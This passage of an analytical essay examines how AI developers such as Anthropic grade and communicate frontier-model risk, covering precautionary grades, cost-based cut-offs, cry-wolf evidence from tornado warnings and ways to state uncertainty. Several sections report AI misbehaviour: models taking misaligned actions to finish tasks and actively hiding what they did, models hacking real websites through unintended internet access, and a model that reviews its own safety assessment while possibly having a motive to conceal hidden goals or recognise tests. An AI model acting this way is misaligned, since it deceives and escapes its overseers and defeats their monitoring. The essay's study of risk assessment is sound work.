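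Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' report, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. That is a stronger claim than "plausible", although she may have meant November's models rather than July's. A single verdict from an organisation can hide such disagreement, as can a single grade.

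Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. In the part of his reply that Scripps News quoted, he neither disputed METR's work nor conceded that the models had crossed the threshold.

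Whether Anthropic's models have reached the threshold matters in practice, even though both sides grade the risk as low. Anthropic's policy lists measures the company plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold. They include ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems check for problems, and internal attack teams that find more ways around its safeguards than its public bounty programmes do. Mowshowitz judged from the August report that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of them. If METR's suspicion is correct, these measures were already overdue in July.

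### Claude reviews the assessment of Claude

Anthropic also had a copy of its own model Claude Mythos 5 review the August report's section on misalignment. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review took 24 minutes.

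Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- Anthropic relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, although the mechanism had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
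- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published an abstract version.

Claude also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued for and against raising the risk grade. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report without doing so.

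The criticisms are useful because people can check them. Anthropic's staff can look up whether the data filter failed, and they confirmed enough to accept the point. A model can also search far more internal material in 24 minutes than an outside reviewer could read in weeks, and it may notice omissions that an outsider could not suspect.

The praise is much weaker evidence. Mythos 5 was one of the two models that the section mainly assessed. If it had hidden misaligned goals, it would have a reason to approve a report that failed to find them, and an approving review would look the same whether or not it had such goals. Even an honest review could repeat the mistakes of other Claude models, since Anthropic trains them in similar ways and uses them for much of its monitoring. The review is therefore close to a second verdict from the same evaluator. Anthropic also chose the question and the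 material, and outsiders cannot see whether it left out anything relevant. A review by a different company's model would remove some of these problems, but Anthropic would have to give that model access to its internal records.

### Who has the final word

None of these reviewers could overrule Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. Mowshowitz lists the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust among the veto points for big advances in capability under the February policy, but neither body routinely sets a grade. At OpenAI the company's leadership decides, and at Google DeepMind an internal governance body has to approve the safety case.

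Outside verdicts are therefore advice, and the developer chooses how to combine them with its own. Anthropic's choices have varied. When its senior people disagreed about misalignment, it published the higher grade, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one. This resembles an any-alarm rule. On automated research, it kept its own view of the threshold, and later in 2026 it again concluded that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached that threshold. If a developer announced its rule in advance, outsiders could judge such decisions more easily, because they could see whether it had followed the rule or picked the verdict it preferred.

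The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report. It did not do so for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should for the next one. METR has carried out its reviews without such a request, but under agreements with the company whose grades it was checking.

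## Should a high grade be published on weak evidence?

A high grade can be the right choice even when a developer has test results, outside reviews and its employees' opinions, and still thinks the model probably falls short of the threshold. This is because failing to flag a model that meets the threshold may do far more harm than a false alarm.

### The cost-based cut-off

Let p be the probability that a model meets the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A high grade is a mistake only if the model is below the threshold, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. A lower grade has an expected cost of p × M. The high grade costs less on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

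p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as harmful, the cut-off is 1%, and if the two errors are equally harmful, it is 50%.

With a cut-off of 10%, almost nine in ten models just above it would be false alarms, but the developer would still be right to give them the high grade. So a false alarm alone is not evidence that the developer judged badly.

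M includes only the harm that a high grade would prevent. If the safeguards would stop half of the harm, M falls from nine times F to 4.5 times F, and the cut-off rises to 18%. M also excludes harm that people could have done with another company's model. F includes the research that legitimate users could not do, some of which might have saved lives.

Tornado forecasters have a similar problem, because people who shelter from a storm that never comes lose time. *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) puts a value on both the lives and the hours, and finds that warnings that gave a probability would lead to fewer expected deaths than the present yes-or-no warnings.

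The cut-off also gives "cannot rule out" a definite meaning. Taken literally, the phrase is true of almost any capable model, so it justifies a high grade only if it means that the probability is above some cut-off. Neither Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4 nor OpenAI's about ChatGPT agent included such a figure.

### When the costs are uncertain

A developer that is unsure how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do should put the average harm of each into the formula. Suppose a miss is equally likely to be 3, 9 or 27 times as harmful as a false alarm. The average is 13, so the cut-off is 1/14, or about 7%. Averaging the cut-offs for the three cases (25%, 10% and 3.6%) would be a mistake, because it gives a cut-off of 13% and underweights the worst case.

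Uncertainty about how bad a false alarm would be has the opposite effect. If the loss from a miss is 9 and the loss from a false alarm is equally likely to be 1/3, 1 or 3, the cut-off rises to about 14%. With both kinds of uncertainty, it returns to 10%.

Averages become hard to use when they depend on an unlikely catastrophe. Add a 1% chance that a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the cut-off for publishing a high grade drops from 10% to below 1%. The cut-off then depends almost entirely on the probability and size of the catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts dispute both the scenarios for AI catastrophes and the key numbers in them, and that most analyses leave this uncertainty implicit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should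 rest on expected harm, but it lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of a biological attack, which are a key input.

People also disagree about how to weigh the two errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that, in setting rules for which companies need an audit, some people would rather tolerate unnecessary audits than missed dangers, while others prefer the reverse.

A developer does not always have to settle these disputes. If reasonable people judge a miss to be between 3 and 27 times as bad as a false alarm, their cut-offs for a high grade range from 25% down to 3.6%. They would all give a high grade to a model with a 40% chance of meeting the threshold and withhold one from a model with a 2% chance. Their disagreement about values affects the grade only when the chance is between 3.6% and 25%.

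### Waiting for another test

Developers can often run another study before they decide. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of meeting the threshold, and a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The grade would stay in force for a year, and the harm from a wrong grade would build up evenly over that time. A three-month study would flag 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones. The chance that the model is capable would be 69% after a flag and 2.7% after a clear result, so either result would settle the grade.

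The table gives expected losses, on a scale where a false alarm that lasts the whole year counts as 1. These losses don't include the cost of the study.

| Policy | First 3 months | Next 9 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower grade, no study | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| High grade, no study | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Lower grade during the study, then follow the result | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| High grade during the study, then follow the result | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

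At 20%, the model is above the cut-off, so the developer should give it the high grade now. The study is still worth running, and the developer should review the grade in three months.

That conclusion depends on whether the developer would withdraw the grade after a clear result. If it never would, publishing a high grade now leads to a loss of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for waiting with the lower grade, so waiting is better. In this example, the early high grade is better only if the chance of withdrawal after a clear result is above 38%. It is uncertain whether developers meet that condition, given how long the precautionary grades in biology have lasted.

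Waiting is worse when a miss causes harm immediately. A developer cannot take back published model weights, so if it releases them with the lower grade, it accepts the full expected loss of 1.80 on the first day, whatever the study later finds. It could delay the release instead, but legitimate users would then have no access to the model for three months.

A study is also worthless if no result could change the decision. If a model is judged 20% likely to be capable, a negative result needs to be only 2.25 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one to lower the estimate to 10%. If the starting estimate is 50%, the result needs to be nine times as likely. Few tests in biology are that good, and even Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was inconclusive. Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations can indicate the latest point at which developers must act, which is a reason not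 to delay action just because another test is planned.

### Arguments for an early grade

One reason to publish early is that some harm is irreversible. A company can't undo an epidemic or take back instructions that a user has already copied. If it runs its model as an online service, it can tighten the safeguards when it sees signs of misuse. This common argument for waiting is reasonable for fraud or crude hacking, where misuse is frequent and the first cases do limited damage. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because the first sign of misuse might be the attack itself, and it fails if someone has stolen the weights.

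An early announcement also gives defenders time. Twenty-seven days before releasing Astra, OpenAI told the public that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Companies could have used those weeks to install overdue updates and limit access to their most important systems. However, the statement didn't identify any kind of software as especially exposed, so it gave them little help in deciding what to fix first. Attackers could read it too, although they gained little from learning that a model they could not use might be good at hacking.

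Publishing a high grade also creates a record, so if the grade proves right, policymakers can look up when the developer knew enough to worry and what it did. Barnett and Thiergart add that worrying test results can build support for safety requirements or more oversight. Creating this kind of common knowledge was one of the original aims of company safety policies, according to the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

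Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company adopted safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure, but that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action by the industry. A precautionary grade can thus justify a company's safeguards for its own model without persuading anyone else. A grade that states only that the company "cannot rule out" a risk is also a poor record, because no later discovery could prove that statement wrong.

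### Arguments against

Critics worry that a High grade loses its meaning if developers give it too freely. If a company gives the grade to every model above 10%, readers cannot tell from the grade whether a model is at 11% or 95%. If every new model gets it, readers cannot use it to compare them.

Better wording solves the first of these problems. A developer can say whether a model meets the threshold or is only being treated as if it does, as OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex did. The second problem remains even if every grade is correct. If all leading models can help a novice make a weapon, they should all be graded High, and a developer that wants to distinguish between them needs another grade above High.

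A more concrete objection is that legitimate researchers lose access. Biologists studying a dangerous virus to design a vaccine ask many of the same questions as someone who wants to spread it. Developers can respond by giving vetted users a less restricted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, an October 2026 proposal for tiered access, argues that existing safety frameworks cover what developers should do as capability rises but include little about who may obtain the capability.

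If vetting halves the harm from a false alarm, the cut-off falls from 10% to about 5%, so a developer with a good access programme should give high grades more readily. But researchers at small companies, or in countries where the developer has few contacts, would find vetting harder than those at well-known universities. They would therefore bear more of the harm, and a single average for F would hide this difference.

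The hardest objection to answer is that developers may settle for saying they "cannot rule out" a risk instead of finding out whether it is real. Once the safeguards are on, the developer has accepted the burden of a possible false alarm, and much of that burden falls on users. In the example above, a study would avoid half of the expected loss from a high grade, but the developer would pay for the study while researchers outside the company received most of the benefit. The tests may also become less informative as models saturate them and nobody needs a better test to justify the grade.

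A developer can answer this only by continuing to investigate. It could set a date for the study and say which results would lead it to confirm or withdraw the grade. Anthropic took a step in that direction when it co-sponsored a larger laboratory trial after the Opus 4 decision. Withdrawing the grade automatically on that date would be a bad way to enforce the promise, because a late study does not reduce the danger. Having to extend the grade publicly and explain the delay would put some pressure on the developer without exposing anyone to more risk.

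### False alarms in tornado warnings

False alarms may make people stop listening to warnings, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. Researchers can test for this effect in other kinds of warnings. Tornado warnings are a good case because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. Individual stories of the effect are easy to find. Nautilus reported that a siren in the town of Carnation had gone off falsely so often that one resident would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

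Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

This effect is large, but forecasters who issue fewer warnings also miss more tornadoes or give people less time. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size, and concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other. Forecasters later made such a trade anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that Simmons saw merit in it, because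 tornadoes are more likely to kill people in places with many false alarms.

Later studies asked people what they did. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed residents within a month of severe weather. Their model implies that the odds of a person taking any protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher. Yet people had little idea what the ratio was, and nearly two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. If residents didn't notice the false alarms, it is unclear why they would respond to them, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

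Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States across four surveys and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. After a false alarm, respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude. However, 44% agreed that false alarms made them more critical of later warnings.

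In contrast, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports that, in a survey of 997 people in Japan, those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. This effect was weaker among people who felt positive about false alarms. People's beliefs about how common false alarms were had no significant relationship to the actual false alarm ratio.

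All of these studies compare people who live in different places or hold different beliefs, so other differences between those people could explain the results. Experiments avoid that problem. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. Raising false alarms from 64% to 68% of the recommendations to salt moderately reduced how often participants followed the advice and how much they trusted it.

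*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an online experiment with people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw the probability of an extreme season, plus a warning if it was 60% or more, and chose how much to pay for protection. By design, about 28% of warnings were false in an accurate system and 57% in one prone to false alarms. People who had used the second system paid less for protection after a warning. But the stated probability had a much larger effect, and people kept responding to it even after many false alarms.

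The evidence supports a real but usually modest cry-wolf effect. The largest estimate is for casualties, the outcome that matters most, so it would be wrong to dismiss the concern. But the experiments, which give the best evidence about cause and effect, found moderate or small effects.

### How far the evidence applies to AI grades

A false alarm that damages trust does harm beyond the restrictions it causes. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani include this effect in a model of flood warnings, where each false alarm makes the system less credible. We can account for the same harm in the cut-off by adding it to F. To raise the cut-off from 10% to 20%, the harm from lost trust would have to be 1.25 times the false alarm's other harm. Lost trust would do that much harm if it created a 14% chance that everyone would ignore one later, correct high grade, or about a 3% chance for each of the next five.

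Losses of that size are possible if a grade works like a tornado warning, which protects people only if they act on it. But most of the protection from a high AI grade comes from safeguards the developer switches on, which work whether or not the public believes the grade. If those safeguards provide 80% of the benefit, lost trust can damage only the rest. The cut-off would then move to 20% only if there were a 69% chance of everyone ignoring a later grade.

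The people who read AI grades also differ from the residents in Trainor and colleagues' survey. They are mostly officials, security teams, journalists and other developers, who can read the reasons for a grade and compare it with earlier ones. They might notice a pattern of false alarms sooner, or forgive it more easily because they understand the trade-off.

Readers of AI grades rarely find out whether a warning was false, whereas people can see within hours whether a tornado warning was right. That makes it harder for a cry-wolf effect to develop through experience, but it also prevents developers from earning trust by being right. Readers have to judge a grade by the reasons given for it. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 41% of people described a false alarm as a justified warning of an event that didn't happen, while 35% described it as a warning without good cause. Developers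 should want outsiders to see their mistaken warnings as justified. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) suggests that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism.

Tornado research does not cover warnings that never end, and AI grades may become such warnings. Readers may stop noticing a grade that stays in force for years across dozens of models, even if it is correct. The tornado evidence therefore gives little reason to withhold a first precautionary grade, but it is much less informative about whether the twentieth will affect readers.

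### Safeguards, grade and announcement

Much of the argument about precautionary grades treats three decisions as one: whether to adopt safeguards, what grade to assign, and whether to announce it. Anthropic's earlier policy joined the first two by defining a capability threshold as a level that signals both more risk and "a corresponding need to upgrade the safeguards" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that general risk management standards separate the stages of analysing a risk, judging whether it is acceptable and reducing it, with communication running alongside them.

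Separating the decisions helps because each has different downsides and therefore needs its own cut-off. The figures in this table are invented, except for the last row, which follows from the ordinary meaning of the words.

| Decision | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Log the model's actions and isolate its test environment | 99 times | 1% |
| Restrict what outside users can do | 9 times | 10% |
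| State that the model meets the threshold | Does not apply | Well above 50% |

A developer can adopt safeguards without assigning a grade when they impose little burden or are easy to reverse. Extra logging during development inconveniences a few employees, and the developer can turn it off if a later test shows that the model does not need it. Anthropic went further when it released Opus 4 under the stricter protections. Safeguards that users can see, such as blocked biology questions, still need a public explanation, or legitimate users will not know why the model refuses or how to ask for access.

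An evaluator can grade a model without adopting safeguards if another company controls the model. A developer is in a similar position once it releases a model's weights, because it can no longer add safeguards to downloaded copies. The grade can still warn others and inform decisions about the next model. But a developer that gives its own online service a high grade and changes nothing has, in effect, accepted the risk, and would need to argue that its existing safeguards are enough.

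A developer can also assign a grade and tell only the government. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's commitment to share information with the appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical level. Telling only the government makes sense for an unreleased model, particularly if a public statement would help attackers. The case for secrecy weakens at release, when outsiders start to bear the risk and the restrictions.

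Finally, a developer can announce that it is uncertain before it assigns any grade, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The threshold for such an announcement can be low, because saying that the company is investigating does little to weaken the label's meaning and lets defenders start preparing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends that staff on a government-led project report a capability well before the risk becomes unacceptable.

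When the evidence is weak, a developer should usually adopt the safeguards and disclose its doubt, provided the probability that the model meets the threshold is above the cut-off for each action. It should not state that the model meets the threshold until it believes so. If a company's policy ties the safeguards to the grade, a precautionary grade is a workable compromise, as long as other people keep the word "precautionary" when they repeat it.

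## How should a published grade state its uncertainty?

A developer can label a capability grade "precautionary". Anthropic has no equivalent label for its risk grades, so when it became less sure of one in August 2026, it changed the grade itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its grade for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Yet Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web. Readers couldn't tell from the grade alone whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less certain about them.

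### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began by dividing misalignment into known and unknown kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it already has reason to expect. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it affects a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors:

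probability that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition. It helps only if someone can estimate the factors, and Anthropic estimated them in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
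| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" in the second row. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely". The current models' training and Anthropic's experience with adversarially designed training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

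These four modest reasons support a strong conclusion only if they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 25% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and the assessors start from even odds. Four independent reasons would reduce the probability of pervasive misalignment to about 5%. If all four could fail together, for example because a model hid its goals from every check, the probability would stay near 25%, and the resulting risk would be about five times as high.

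Anthropic therefore relies heavily on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model that cannot plan without revealing it in its written reasoning or actions would struggle to defeat every check at once. Anthropic acknowledged that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. It listed that possibility among its limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

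The argument so far supports a grade of "very low". Anthropic then raised the grade by one category because its uncertainty had grown, and Axios reported that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In one evaluation, according to Mowshowitz, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. The incidents make the last column of the table less convincing, because safeguards that depend on someone noticing misbehaviour are less likely to work if nobody noticed these cases at the time.

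Mowshowitz agreed with the overall grade of "low", as did Jurkovic and colleagues in their review for METR. But he pointed out that Anthropic could have reached it without adjusting for uncertainty. Anthropic separately grades one part of the risk, misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, as "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall grade could not have been "very low". He is right if "low" means the same thing in both places, but readers cannot check this without numbers for both grades.

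### The other grades in the two reports

Anthropic's February report graded four risks, and at least two of the grades had risen by August.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low | More uncertainty after security incidents |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Saturated tests |
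| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher, presumably low | Filters had been off |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Apparently unchanged | None, though Anthropic rewrote the threshold |

The table in Anthropic's February report grades the risk from automated research as "very low", and METR reviewed the section as an argument for "very low". Going by that table, three of the four grades later rose. ai.rud.is counted only two, writing that the grade for automated research stayed at "low". The confusion probably comes from a sentence under the table, where Anthropic wrote that it believed risks were "low" for all four threat models.

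By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Heavier use and less informative tests gave the company good reason to be less confident.

The change for known weapons had a different cause. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million exchanges there. According to a Russian news report, iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff turned off both the blocking and the logging. No monitoring system therefore detected the traffic, and Anthropic could find it only by going back to the raw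 transcripts.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Reviewers read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. If those 62 were a random sample, as many as 56 of the flagged transcripts could still be malicious (the 95% upper limit is about 5%). If the reviewers chose the most worrying ones, the result is more reassuring. Either way, the review could not find malicious use in conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

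iXBT also reported a second lapse. In April, Anthropic learned that several contractors had found a vulnerability and obtained a key to its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without biological filters for about two weeks.

Anthropic's February report listed real-time classifiers among the protections behind its risk grade of "very low but not negligible". According to iXBT, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The grade was therefore too low when Anthropic published it, even if no contractor misused a model, because it describes the risk of harm rather than whether harm occurred.

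A list of assumptions would have helped, but a statement of confidence probably would not have, since Anthropic did not know about the problem. If Anthropic had written that the grade assumed its filters were working for everyone outside the company, a reader could have asked how it had checked this. Anyone who later learned of the failure would also have seen at once that the grade needed revising. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely, which is a reason to lower confidence in every grade that relies on its safeguards.

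### One scale or two

Anthropic's approach puts everything on one scale, so more uncertainty means a higher grade. With only a few categories, the company has had to add qualifications to show smaller changes:

| Date | Main models | Grade for misalignment or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
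| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

By April, Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they did. Anthropic needed to report a higher risk than before but did not think "low" was right. The June grade looks lower than April's only because Anthropic left out the qualification. Mythos 5 also appears in the last two rows. Model 2 is somewhat more capable, but Anthropic said it gave the higher grade because of its own uncertainty.

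Alternatively, a grade can report likelihood and confidence separately. US intelligence agencies do this under Intelligence Community Directive 203, a 2015 set of standards for analysts. Analysts choose one of seven levels of likelihood, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and explain how confident they are in the basis for the judgement. They may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

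The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar system. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. It uses these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels. When it can also estimate a probability, it adds a term such as "likely". Under this system, Anthropic would have had to show in the rating itself that its senior people disagreed about the misalignment grade.

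An invented example shows what a reader learns from each design. Suppose "very low" means a yearly risk of catastrophe below 0.1%, and "low" means 0.1% to 1%. A developer has estimated its risk at 0.05%. In one future, its next model is more capable, and good evidence puts the risk at 0.35%. In another, the model is no more dangerous, but the developer discovers a 10% chance that its monitoring does not work. The risk is still 0.05% if the monitoring works and 3% if it doesn't, so the average is:

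0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.345%

| What changed | One scale | Two scales | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more capable | Low | Low, with high confidence | Stronger safeguards |
| The monitoring may not work | Low | Very low, with low confidence | A check of the monitoring |

The one-scale grade is a sound guide to action because the decision rule for safeguards depends on the average probability. A reader who saw "very low, with low confidence" and acted on 0.05% would underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven. But the one-scale grade doesn't show the value of further investigation. In the first case, a thorough check would change the estimate very little. In the second, it would most likely lower the estimate to 0.05%, but there is a 10% chance it would reveal a risk 60 times that.

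The one-scale grade is also ambiguous when it falls. If Anthropic returns to "very low" in its next report, it may have better safeguards, or it may just have become more comfortable with the same ones.

Rating likelihood and confidence on separate scales also has weaknesses. Journalists can leave the confidence rating out of a headline, and a company that wants to look safe can publish a reassuring likelihood with a warning that few people read. The word "confidence" is also vague. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) distinguishes three meanings: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how far new information could move the estimate. For the August grade, the incidents are relevant to the reliability of the evidence, and the argument among senior staff is relevant to the range of reasonable opinion. How far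 new information could move the estimate matters most to someone deciding whether to pay for another study, and it needs its own sentence.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing the cautious grade first, then the grade its central argument supports, and the reason they differ. Anthropic gave this information in the text of its report. More readers would see it if it were part of the grade, for example "low (very low if our monitoring works as we believe)".

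### How readers interpret "unlikely"

Either design can fail if readers and authors understand the words differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered this in 1951 after his office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who had agreed to the wording gave him figures ranging from 20% to 80%. In a later experiment, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the probability phrase, and their answers varied widely for most phrases.

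In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 people 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the uncertainty phrase in each was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the words, some also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range next to the phrase in the sentence.

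Participants read the IPCC's phrases for high probabilities as lower than intended and its phrases for low probabilities as higher, so their estimates were too close to 50%. Their answers also varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Including numbers in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the official meanings. Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014).

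Readers interpret probability phrases much more accurately when the numerical range appears beside each phrase. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the US intelligence terms for probability on 924 people online. One group saw the range in brackets after each phrase, such as "very unlikely (5–20%)". A second could click to open a table of definitions, a third saw the range when they moved the mouse over the phrase, and a fourth got no definitions. On average, 66% of answers in the first group matched the official meaning, compared with 32% in the fourth. The table and the mouse-over ranges made no substantial difference. A developer that defined its terms in an appendix would therefore probably do little to help readers understand them.

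Official definitions also differ from each other:

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest term | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Anthropic's claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" would cover any probability up to 10% under the IPCC's definition, but would mean at least 5% under the American one. Neither scale includes "somewhat unlikely".

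Neither scale would suit the final grade either. The IPCC's lowest term covers both a one in a hundred chance and a one in a million chance, and that difference matters greatly for a catastrophe. A scale for AI risk would need most of its categories below 1%.

People may also attach a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe event, as Harris and Corner (2011) found in *Communicating Environmental Risks*. Readers might therefore overestimate the probability behind "very unlikely" when it concerns a biological attack, and underestimate it when it concerns a minor fault. But most of these experiments used members of the public, and specialists who read many risk reports may be more consistent. "Low risk" is harder to interpret than any phrase in the experiments, because it combines probability with severity.

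A number helps only if readers know what event it refers to. In February, Anthropic prioritized kinds of sabotage that could make another global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. A 50% increase adds one percentage point if that catastrophe has a 2% chance, and five if it has a 10% chance. Anthropic also distinguishes the risk that its own models add from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The publisher needs to specify which of these a grade covers.

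A range shows how confident the developer is and answers much of the usual objection to numbers, which is that they look more precise than the evidence allows. Nobody has data on how often misaligned models cause catastrophes, so a single figure such as 0.3% would be a guess. In the invented example, the developer could report 0.2% to 0.5% for the more capable model and 0.05% to 3% for the one with doubtful monitoring. Readers would see that the second estimate might change a lot. The developer should also say what the ends of the range mean, because in the second case the true value is probably at one end or the other, not in the middle.

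### Reporting the evidence behind a grade

Even a well-worded grade is hard to assess if the developer doesn't describe its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in.

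STREAM covers what a developer should report, from the design of a test to the conclusion drawn from it. The developer should explain which threat the test is relevant to, what score would be worrying, and how it wrote and graded the questions. It should identify the version of the model it tested, say whether safeguards were on, and describe how it elicited the model's capabilities. It should report the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty, compare the model's scores with those of people, and describe those people's expertise. In its conclusion, it should say what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how it expects the next models to perform, and whether the people involved disagreed.

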